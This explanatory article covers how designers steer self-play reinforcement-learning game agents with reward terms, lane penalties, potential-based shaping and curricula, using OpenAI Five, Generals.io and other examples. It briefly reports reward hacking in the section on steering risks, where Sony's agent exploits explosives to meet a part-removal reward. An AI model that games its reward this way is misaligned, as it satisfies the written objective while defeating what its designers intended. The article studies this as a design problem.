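# Making self-play agents follow intended behaviour through rewards and curricula

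## Self-play, rewards and the behaviour a designer wants

Self-play trains an agent, usually a neural network, by having it play a game against current or past copies of itself. The agent starts by playing at random, receives a numerical reward for doing well, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earned more of it. The method has produced agents that beat the best human players at Go, chess, poker and some video games. But the designer chooses only the reward, so the agent may learn a strategy the designer didn't intend.

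OpenAI ran into this with OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five play Dota 2, with each player controlling one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Small computer-controlled units walk along the lanes, and heroes kill them for gold. Partway through training, the agents began moving as a group of five along a single lane and fighting whoever came towards them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a large local minimum, which earned more reward in the short run but less in the long run because the team gave up the resources of the other lanes. OpenAI penalised heroes for straying from randomly assigned lanes, though a later comparison suggested that the agents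 may not have needed the penalty.

### How a self-play agent learns

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities over its actions. When a badly wounded enemy is in view, a Dota policy might give attacking a probability of 80% and split the rest among the other actions. OpenAI Five's policy was a recurrent network with about 159 million parameters, and five copies of it, one per hero, played as a team.

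What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards it will collect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each time step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 today. Tiny changes in $\gamma$ matter a great deal in a long game. OpenAI (2018) reported raising it from 0.998 to 0.9997 in the course of training, which stretched the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. Under the lower value, gold that arrives in five minutes counts for about 1% of its face value, and under the higher one for about half. An agent that discounts steeply has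 a perfectly good reason to take the fight in front of it and forget the other lanes.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q$ is the expected return after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is the average expected return from that state. Their difference, the advantage $A$, measures how much better the action is than average. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, so if joining a group fight gives a higher return than the agent expected, it will join group fights more often. OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of this method that clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once.

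An agent that learns this way only gets evidence about things it tries, so it can stay stuck in a local minimum. Once the heroes nearly always walk together, few games include a hero earning gold alone in another lane. And because the opponents are copies with the same habit, a hero who does go off alone may well run into all five of them.

The choice of opponents is therefore part of the training method. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions are meant to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which the agent needs only a narrow set of tricks to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against other opponents.

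Two ideas from game theory describe where this process can end up. A best response is the strategy that does best against given opponents,

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is already playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means both players pick each throw a third of the time.

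A stable equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both prisoners lie, they serve 2 years each, and if both confess, they serve 7. If only one confesses, he serves 1 year and the liar serves 8. Confessing is the best response whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both confess and serve 7 years each instead of 2.

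In one form of self-play, each new policy is a best response to the one before. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if this sequence stops changing, the final strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but it also gives a counterexample in which the sequence never stops changing. The same problem occurs in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors, where paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle repeats.

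### Why self-play does not favour human-looking play

No term in these formulas refers to people, so if two policies win equally often, training does not favour the one that divides up roles the way a professional team would.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this hardly matters for strength. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. With more players, or with shared interests, the guarantee disappears. There may be many equilibria, and *Securing Equal Share* (2024) found in a small voting game that which one self-play reaches can depend solely on the starting point.

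*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on an arbitrary 1-point lever and score perfectly with the partner they trained with. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, they failed to coordinate at all. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play aimed at the highest team score never picks it.

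Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, is a much larger case. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the version without negotiation, using no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, a single DORA agent underperformed among six agents built on human data, while a single human-data agent did extremely badly among six DORA agents. A difference in strength alone can't easily explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had probably reached an equilibrium incompatible with the human one.

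Agents trained by self-play sometimes play in ways that look human. OpenAI Five learned to give up its own safer lane in exchange for control of the enemy's, a tactic that the commentator Blitz said he had picked up only after eight years of playing. It also departed from human custom, such as by giving early gold to support heroes, who usually have the lowest priority for it. The resemblance is weak evidence that self-play finds human strategies by itself, because OpenAI built the reward mostly from quantities that human players track, such as kills and net worth. Berner and colleagues think this probably influenced the style of play.

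### Three reasons for specifying behaviour

Sometimes the designer just wants a stronger agent and learning has stalled. The lane penalty is an example, since OpenAI wanted wins and cared about lanes only as a way to get them. This kind of help should be judged by whether the agent ends up stronger than one trained without it. OpenAI made one such comparison on a one-against-one version of Dota. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best bot trained with the fuller reward. But the help is not always necessary. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach the one-against-one bot to delay its own units by blocking their path, a standard technique among human players. A two-against-two model that a team member left running over his holiday learned to do this without the special reward.

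An agent playing an exact copy of itself wins about half the time however good it is, so its strength also has to be measured against other opponents. Berner and colleagues rated their agent against a pool of 83 fixed reference agents.

In other cases the designer wants a particular behaviour for its own sake. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, a project at Sony, give the example of a robot that should clean quietly because the baby is asleep. The same need arises in games. Li and colleagues note that artificial players often stand in for people who drop out of a match, and an agent that replaces a medic should play as a medic, not as a sniper. The designer may accept a weaker agent in such cases. Success means that the agent shows the requested behaviour and performs well enough for the user.

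The remaining reason is compatibility with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play can do without it in competition but not in cooperation. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human blunders. In their cooperative example, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human doesn't take the matching action and both get 1.

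The experiments used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two chefs fill a pot with onions and deliver the soup. Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse with a model trained to imitate people. Agents did much better with that model if they had trained alongside a separate imitation model. Trials with real people showed the same pattern, less strongly. The imitation model was presumably the most human-looking of the three, but in simulation it tended to score between the other two, so looking human is a different target from working well with humans.

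An agent that knows the best recipe can still cooperate badly. In a later Overcooked experiment, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent that had learned to make the efficient onion soup wrecked the plan of a partner who wanted to make tomato soup. To test compatibility, a designer measures the agent's score with people or, if that isn't possible, with stand-ins for them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still relies on stand-ins and on cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents.

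The same technique can serve different purposes, and the right test of it depends on the purpose. Several systems, including the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, penalised the learner for moving away from human play. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), this was usually done to make learning more efficient and help exploration, whereas the paper's own aim was to model people and coordinate with them. A higher win rate against other machines would count as success for the first purpose but would be little evidence of success for the second.

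### Adherence and task performance

Adherence is a measure of how much an agent shows the requested behaviour. Task performance is how well it plays the game. For a Dota agent with assigned lanes, the share of time it spends in them would measure adherence, and games won would measure task performance. An agent could have high adherence and still lose games.

Capobianco and colleagues report both win rate and a style score for an agent in Horizon Forbidden West, an action game whose heroine fights animal-like robots. For most styles, the score is the share of the agent's damage that it deals in the requested way. When asked to use one particular weapon, the agent scored 1.00 and won 88% of its fights. When asked to deal electric-shock damage, it scored only 0.41 but won 99%, so the shock style would look more successful if judged by win rate alone.

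Even so, an adherence score of 0.41 may not be as poor as it sounds. Adherence scores mean little without some idea of what is attainable, and an agent trained only on the shock style reached 0.56 and won just 71% of its fights.

The two measures can also conflict. As Capobianco and colleagues increased the weight on hand-to-hand combat, the win rate fell from close to 1.0 to 0.4. They let the user choose the trade-off, which seems right, but someone first has to plot the win rate against the weight. The total reward can't replace that plot, because it adds the reward for style to the reward for winning and so can rise while the agent wins less.

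### The means of steering, and their risks

Designers have five main levers, which they often combine:

- A behaviour term is an extra reward or penalty, as in $r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{behaviour}}$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the behaviour counts against the task reward.
- A conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, takes the requested style or role $z$ as an input, so that one network can play in many ways on demand.
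- A reference policy is a fixed policy, often one that imitates human games. The learner pays a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from the reference, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- A constraint sets a required level of the behaviour, for example at most 5% of the time outside the assigned lane, and the agent maximises the task reward within that limit.
- A curriculum is the choice and order of opponents, scenarios and rule settings that the agent trains on. OpenAI Five's 20% of games against old versions is a simple one.

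Each method of shaping an agent's behaviour creates new ways for it to fail. In reward hacking, the agent scores well on the written reward without doing what the designer meant. Sony's agent, when asked to remove parts from enemy machines, learned to blow several off at once with explosives. Steering can also reduce exploration, because an agent that learns early to avoid an action never finds out when that action would have helped. Finally, the behaviour can fail outside the training conditions. Sony's agent trained against single enemies, and its win rate fell from 0.75 against one Thunderjaw, among the toughest machines in the game, to 0.23 against two, although two would be harder for any player.

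## When an added reward or penalty changes what self-play learns

An added reward can help an agent find a strategy that the task reward already favours, or it can make a different strategy the best one. The effect depends on the added reward's mathematical form and, in self-play, on the opponents, because they usually receive the same reward and adapt to it.

### Shaping that cancels out

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step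 forward and one step back therefore give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

The cure is to take the 3 away again whenever the agent steps back. The round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, such as a rough estimate of how close the agent is to winning. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

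$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its other rewards. To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards over a whole game:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each later state is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel and only the potential of the starting state remains. No policy can influence where the game starts, so the shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

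If the game stops after $T$ steps, a second term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, remains in the sum. Designers therefore set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, if the potential measures territory, an agent that loses the game still earns a reward for the territory it holds at the end.

For any policy, shaping also subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the quantities that the learning algorithm estimates, so $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $V(s)$ becomes $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. The advantage is the difference between them, so it stays the same, and the policy gradient would too if the advantages were perfectly accurate.

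Shaping can still help because a real learner starts with poor estimates. Without shaping, a win at the end of a long game changes the estimates for early moves only gradually, while a good potential rewards those moves at once. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. The designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess at how good each state is.

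The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy, which the designer doesn't know, but a crude estimate may be good enough. Klassen describes a grid world in which an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a fair estimate of the number of steps remaining, and the potential is the negative of that number.

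Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless in some games, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### The price of the guarantee

The guarantee is a problem for a designer who wants a particular behaviour for its own sake. Suppose a hero starts in its assigned lane and the potential is 1 inside the lane and 0 outside. A hero that leaves at once and never comes back loses 1. A hero that stays loses $1 - \gamma$ at every step, because the next state's potential is discounted, and over an endless game the discounted losses also add up to 1. Potential-based shaping can steer the agent towards the lane early in training, but it can't make staying there worthwhile if roaming wins more games.

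To keep an agent in its lane, the designer needs a term that doesn't cancel, such as a fixed penalty for every step outside the lane. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and roaming for 200 steps against fixed opponents raises the probability of winning from 50% to 55%. The expected score then rises from 0 to 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the penalty must exceed 0.1 / 200 = 0.0005 per step to make roaming worse than staying.

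In self-play this sum can be badly wrong because the opponents change. If they are copies of the agent, they receive the penalty too, and the value of roaming changes as they adjust.

### Several learners at once

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the cancellation argument to games. If every other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its potential-based rewards again add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever it does, so shaping doesn't change its best responses. Since Nash equilibria consist of best responses, the game has the same equilibria with or without shaping, no matter how many agents receive it or whether they share a potential.

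The converse also carries over. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that if an added reward for moving between states is not potential-based, it changes the equilibria of some game. *ARMS* (2026) uses the same argument from best responses to equilibria for games whose rules involve no chance. It proves that a new reward preserves the equilibria of such a game if it ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow.

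But shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky route on which both agents must pick one of two actions. If their picks match, they gain 10, and if not, they lose 10. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching on either action. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe route.

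Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the experiment 100 times, with agents that each learned on their own. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome, a match, 72% of the time. That rose to 100% with a potential that increased along the path to a match, and fell to 0% with one that increased towards a mismatch. In the last case, the agents took the safe route rather than learning to mismatch, presumably because the potential kept leading them into the −10 until the first agent learned to avoid the risky choice.

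A fourth set of agents received plain bonuses for reaching certain states, instead of potential-based rewards. The bonus was 10 for taking the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. With the game's own payoffs included, a mismatch brings 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match brings 10 + 10 = 20 and the safe route brings 9. The agents learned to mismatch. Potential-based rewards can't have this effect, because the bonus is subtracted when the agents leave the state.

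So potential-based shaping gives the designer some control over behaviour when several equilibria exist. In the lever game described earlier, for example, agents can settle on any of nine equally good levers, and a potential might well steer separate training runs towards the same one. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used shaping to encourage simulated football players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates and to take on specific roles. Shaping can nudge the team towards one workable division of roles over another, but a role that is part of no equilibrium won't be stable even with the shaping.

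### A penalty on rock

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show exactly what an ordinary penalty does when both players pay it. What follows is a derivation, not a reported experimental finding. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a player also pays $\lambda$ every time it plays rock. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, the expected payoffs are

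$$U(\text{rock}) = s - p - \lambda, \qquad U(\text{paper}) = r - s, \qquad U(\text{scissors}) = p - r$$

A player will mix all three throws only if they pay equally, since otherwise it would drop the worst one. The three payoffs add up to $-\lambda$, so each of them must equal $-\lambda/3$. Setting $r - s$ and $p - r$ to that value, and using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the equilibrium for penalties between 0 and 1:

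$$r = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad p = \frac{1-\lambda}{3}, \qquad s = \frac{1+\lambda}{3}$$

The penalty on rock changes how often the players choose paper and scissors, but not how often they choose rock. At $\lambda = 0.3$, both players choose rock 33.3% of the time, paper 23.3% and scissors 43.3%. The expected reward is then 0.433 − 0.233 − 0.3 = −0.1 for rock, 0.333 − 0.433 = −0.1 for paper and 0.233 − 0.333 = −0.1 for scissors, so neither player can gain by switching.

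This is because a player's equilibrium mix depends on what keeps the *opponent* indifferent. Paper and scissors carry no penalty, and they have equal payoffs only when $r - s = p - r$, which gives $r = 1/3$ whatever the size of $\lambda$. The penalty makes rock less attractive, but the opponent also shifts from paper to scissors, so rock wins more often and loses less often, just enough to keep its payoff level with the other two.

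Play changes abruptly when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Scissors then scores higher than rock against every throw (−1 compared with $-\lambda$ against rock, 1 compared with $-1-\lambda$ against paper, and 0 compared with $1-\lambda$ against scissors), so neither player ever chooses rock. Without rock, scissors beats paper and loses to nothing, so both players always choose scissors.

The last column of this table shows the average wins minus losses per game for a newcomer who receives no penalty and always plays rock against one of these agents.

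| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Newcomer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 63.3% | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

A designer who judged the penalty by how often the agents play rock would see no effect at 0.3 or 0.9, and might reasonably keep raising it. Just above 1, the agents stop playing rock entirely, as intended, but the newcomer then wins every game. Games between the two trained agents don't reveal this weakness, because both always play scissors and draw. The newcomer also has an advantage at smaller penalties. Below $\lambda = 1$, it gains $2\lambda/3$ per game because the agents play too little paper.

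It matters that both players are penalised. If only one is, and $\lambda$ is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which the penalised player uses each throw a third of the time and the unpenalised player shifts towards scissors. The penalised player is then as hard to exploit as it was without the penalty, because its training opponent would exploit any shortage of paper. This suggests that a designer who must penalise a useful action should include some opponents who can use it without penalty.

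These calculations describe the equilibrium, but self-play by repeated best responses still cycles when the penalty is below 1, as it does without a penalty. In real games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, many actions are clearly good or bad whatever the opponent does, and penalising one of them may simply make agents use it less. But when an action is valuable because it stops opponents from overusing another action, its frequency is a poor measure of the penalty's effect.

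### Subtracting the opponent's reward

The penalty on rock also means that rock-paper-scissors is no longer zero-sum, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If both players throw rock, both are worse off. The problem is more serious with bonuses, because two teams rewarded for collecting gold could both earn high rewards in a long, peaceful game.

OpenAI Five's designers dealt with this through a zero-sum correction. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. For a behaviour term $b$ in a two-player game that already has a zero-sum task reward, the corrected reward of player $i$ against player $j$ is

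$$\tilde r_i = r_{\text{task},i} + \lambda\,(b_i - b_j)$$

The consequences that follow are again derivations from this formula, not findings that Berner and colleagues reported.

In a game where both players move once, simultaneously, and the behaviour term depends only on a player's own move, the correction doesn't change best responses. Player $i$ can't influence $j$'s choice, so $b_j$ adds the same amount to each of $i$'s options. In the rock-paper-scissors example with $\lambda = 0.3$, the opponent plays rock a third of the time, so each of the player's throws gains 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. All three payoffs rise from −0.1 to 0, and the equilibrium doesn't change.

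The corrected game is zero-sum again, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a score of at least 0 in it. But that score includes compensation for the opponent's penalties. On wins and losses alone, the newcomer who always plays rock still comes out 0.2 per game ahead.

If a win already scores 1 and a loss −1, subtracting the opponent's entire reward counts the result twice, making a win worth 2 and a loss −2. The penalty then matters half as much relative to winning, so a $\lambda$ of 0.3 behaves like one of 0.15. Subtracting only the opponent's behaviour terms keeps the original balance.

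In a longer game, the correction can also change the strategy, because an agent's moves affect the situations its opponent faces later, and so the penalties the opponent incurs. Each of those penalties is added to the agent's reward. Suppose each side loses 0.01 for every step outside its lane, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. An agent that keeps its opponent out of lane for 50 extra steps gains 0.5. It would do so even if this cut its own probability of winning from 60% to 36%, because its expected score from the win or loss would fall by only 0.48.

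Sometimes this effect is useful to the designer. If the penalty is for dying, the correction rewards the agent for killing enemies, which is usually part of winning anyway. But if the penalty only enforces a style of play, the correction rewards the agent for making its opponent break that style, which the designer didn't intend.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The difference between two potential-based rewards is itself potential-based, with potential $\Phi_i - \Phi_j$, so the rewards for forcing an opponent into a bad position cancel over the course of the game, like all the other shaping rewards.

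### Shaped and unshaped agents in Generals.io

The best controlled evidence on shaping in a large self-play game comes from Generals.io, a browser strategy game. Two players spread across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Fog hides everything except a player's own territory and the squares next to it. Land and captured castles produce more troops, so an early lead tends to grow.

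Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong human players, using 16,320 games, and then improved it through self-play. With a reward only for winning or losing, the agent soon became very aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. Straka and Schmid then added a potential built from the logarithms of three ratios, comparing the agent's land, army and castles with the opponent's. With this addition, the agent built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks.

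The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. The margin of error was about 2 percentage points, which accounts only for chance in individual games. The comparison involved one agent of each kind, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The gap was much narrower when each played the agent that only imitated humans. The shaped agent won 73.6% of those games and the unshaped one won 68.8%. Perhaps the shaped agent was particularly good at exploiting the unshaped agent's recklessness.

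Potential-based shaping doesn't change which strategies are best, but it can change how an agent plays before it has learned one of them. An agent trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor is still at that stage, so the change in style is consistent with the theory. If this explanation is right, the benefit of shaping should shrink as training continues.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more careful comparison that bears on this. They trained eight agents from scratch, without human games. Four received only the win-or-loss reward, and four also received a potential-based reward for leads in army and land. Everything else was the same, and each shaped run had an unshaped partner with the same random seed. The potential in this experiment was

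$$\Phi(s) = 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}, -1, 1\right) + 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}, -1, 1\right)$$

where $a$ and $l$ are the player's army and land, $a'$ and $l'$ are the opponent's, and the clip function keeps each part between −1 and 1. An agent that goes from equality to an army one and a half times the size of its opponent's earns about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the value of a win, and gives it back if the lead disappears. Swapping the players only changes the sign of $\Phi$, so the shaping is zero-sum without any correction. Straka and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end of the game.

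They saved copies of the agents throughout training and had every pair of copies play 256 games. On average, the shaped agents were behind for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they led by 150 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 150-point lead predicts a score of about 70%, and they won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to about 90 points, and they won 65% of direct games.

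The shaped agent's lead varied widely between pairs. At 48 hours, two of the four pairs were level, with differences of 2 and −1 points, but the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 in the other two. The best unshaped agent had a higher rating than two of the shaped ones. With only four pairs, the fall in the average lead from 150 to 90 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The experiment measured only strength, so it doesn't show whether the aggressive style also faded.

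The final agent in the same project received no reward shaping. It trained for seven days on four processors, using roughly ten times as many game turns as the agents in the comparison. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A reward based only on winning or losing was enough for superhuman play, even though the agent's self-play games averaged about 730 turns.

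The agent still had help early in learning. A beginner that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so Straka and colleagues started with the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the distance in stages. They also report a 22–1 record against the shaped agent of 2025, with the one loss due to a connection failure. The two agents differ in network design, training method and computing power, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage of shaping would narrow further with longer training. The eight comparison runs stopped at 48 hours, with half of the shaped agents still well ahead.

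## Penalising agents for leaving their lanes in OpenAI Five

OpenAI penalised agents by a fixed amount for every moment a hero spent outside its lane. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty was not guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged, so it could have steered the agents towards a worse one. OpenAI limited this risk by applying the penalty only during training, and only for part of each game.

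### How lane assignment worked

At the start of each training game, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero a subset of the three lanes. One hero might have to stay in the top lane while another could use both the middle and the bottom. Each hero's network received its teammates' assignments as well as its own, since Berner and colleagues list three lane values for each of the five allied heroes among the agent's observations. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, a hero lost reward for leaving its lanes, as OpenAI explained in 2018. After that, it could go anywhere without penalty. In evaluation games, OpenAI assigned every hero all three lanes.

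OpenAI used the penalty to encourage exploration, so that the agents would experience many ways of spreading out across the map, including ones they would not have tried by themselves. Suppose each hero was independently assigned one of the seven possible subsets of lanes, all equally likely. The five heroes would then have a lane in common in about 18% of games. In the other 82%, at least one hero would be penalised if all five walked down the same lane.

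Li and colleagues describe the penalty differently, as a way to reinforce lane discipline. If that had been the aim, the final agent would look like a failure. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, found in replays of both games against the world champions that the agents changed lanes often. Human players tend to pick a lane and switch perhaps once, but OpenAI Five's heroes began looking for chances to attack in other lanes as soon as they reached level 3. Berner and colleagues also observed that the final agent moved heroes around the map much more than people do. The evaluation setting allowed this movement, so it doesn't count as poor adherence, but it suggests that the penalty left no strong habit of staying in one place.

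### How large the penalty was

OpenAI's 2018 description of the reward gave the penalty as 0.02, without a unit of time, while Berner and colleagues list 0.15 per second. These are probably the same penalty, with 0.02 applied at each action. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times per second, and 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15.

The last column of this table, calculated from the published rewards, shows how long a hero would have to be out of its lanes to lose the same amount.

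| Event | Reward | Equivalent time out of lane |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | 6 | 40 seconds |
| Winning the game | 5 | 33 seconds |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | 15 seconds |
| Dying | −1 | 7 seconds |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | 4 seconds |
| Killing a lane unit for its gold | about 0.4 | 3 seconds |

The rewards in the table can't be compared directly. Going by the listed values alone, an agent would lose 5.1 for spending 34 seconds in the wrong lane, slightly more than it gains for a win.

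One reason is that OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrinks with the game time $T$:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho \times 0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so without this factor the large late-game rewards would dominate learning. The factor also shrinks the lane penalty, to 0.09 per second after 10 minutes and 0.054 after 20. At those rates, a hero loses as much reward as a win brings after 56 and 93 seconds out of lane, respectively. The factor makes little difference early in the game, when lanes matter most. If the penalty applied throughout the first 10 minutes, a hero that spent that whole time in the wrong lane would lose about 70, compared with 90 without the factor.

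Discounting makes the lane penalty larger relative to the reward for winning, because the penalty arrives at once and the win may be 40 minutes away. Berner and colleagues describe discounting by its horizon, roughly the period over which the agent adds up future rewards. By the end of training, OpenAI Five's horizon was 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At the start of a 40-minute game, the reward of 5 for a win was therefore worth about $5 \times e^{-2400/840} = 0.29$, which a hero would lose in two seconds out of lane.

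Winning mattered more than you would think from that figure, because the agent collected many other rewards on the way to a win. Damage to the main building earned up to 5 on top of the 5 for the win, and a team usually has to destroy towers and perhaps barracks first. The time factor shrinks these rewards too, so at 40 minutes the damage to the main building is worth about 0.65. The zero-sum correction described earlier also widens the gap between winning and losing from 5 to 10.

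It is better to compare the penalty with what a hero could earn in the next minute or so. Each unit of gold earns a reward of 0.006, so a hero would need an extra 25 gold per second to make up for being out of lane, or would need to kill one more lane unit about every three seconds than it could have killed by staying. The penalty was therefore severe, and only a short trip with a large reward was likely to be worthwhile.

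The published rewards can also mislead in other ways. Killing an enemy hero has a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which both earn reward, and OpenAI found the total too high without the subtraction. Read alone, the −0.6 wrongly suggests that kills were discouraged. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero earned reward for gaining gold and didn't lose that reward when it spent or lost the gold, so the terms don't cancel.

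### Training without the penalty

A later ablation, a training run with one component removed, cast doubt on the penalty. Berner and colleagues report that lane assignment "provided little benefit" in that run.

OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which an agent that plays at random scores 0 and an 8.3-point lead means winning about 80% of games. Its ablations generally covered about a week of early training, on a much smaller scale than the main run. Many of the comparisons stopped at or before a rating of 175, while the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, or a win rate of roughly 58%, so researchers can't detect a small benefit by comparing a single pair of runs.

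An ablation like this is good evidence that agents can learn the early stages of the game about as fast without the penalty, but weak evidence about the rest of training. The agents might get stuck in a single lane later on, or have a weakness that only human opponents would exploit. The rating might not reflect such a weakness, because most of the reference opponents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five.

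The ablation also can't show whether the penalty helped when OpenAI introduced it, because other parts of the system had since changed. For example, OpenAI Five's horizon started at 60 seconds, while the ablations normally used 180. As described earlier, steep discounting gives an agent a reason to ignore the other lanes, so perhaps the longer horizon was enough to make them attractive.

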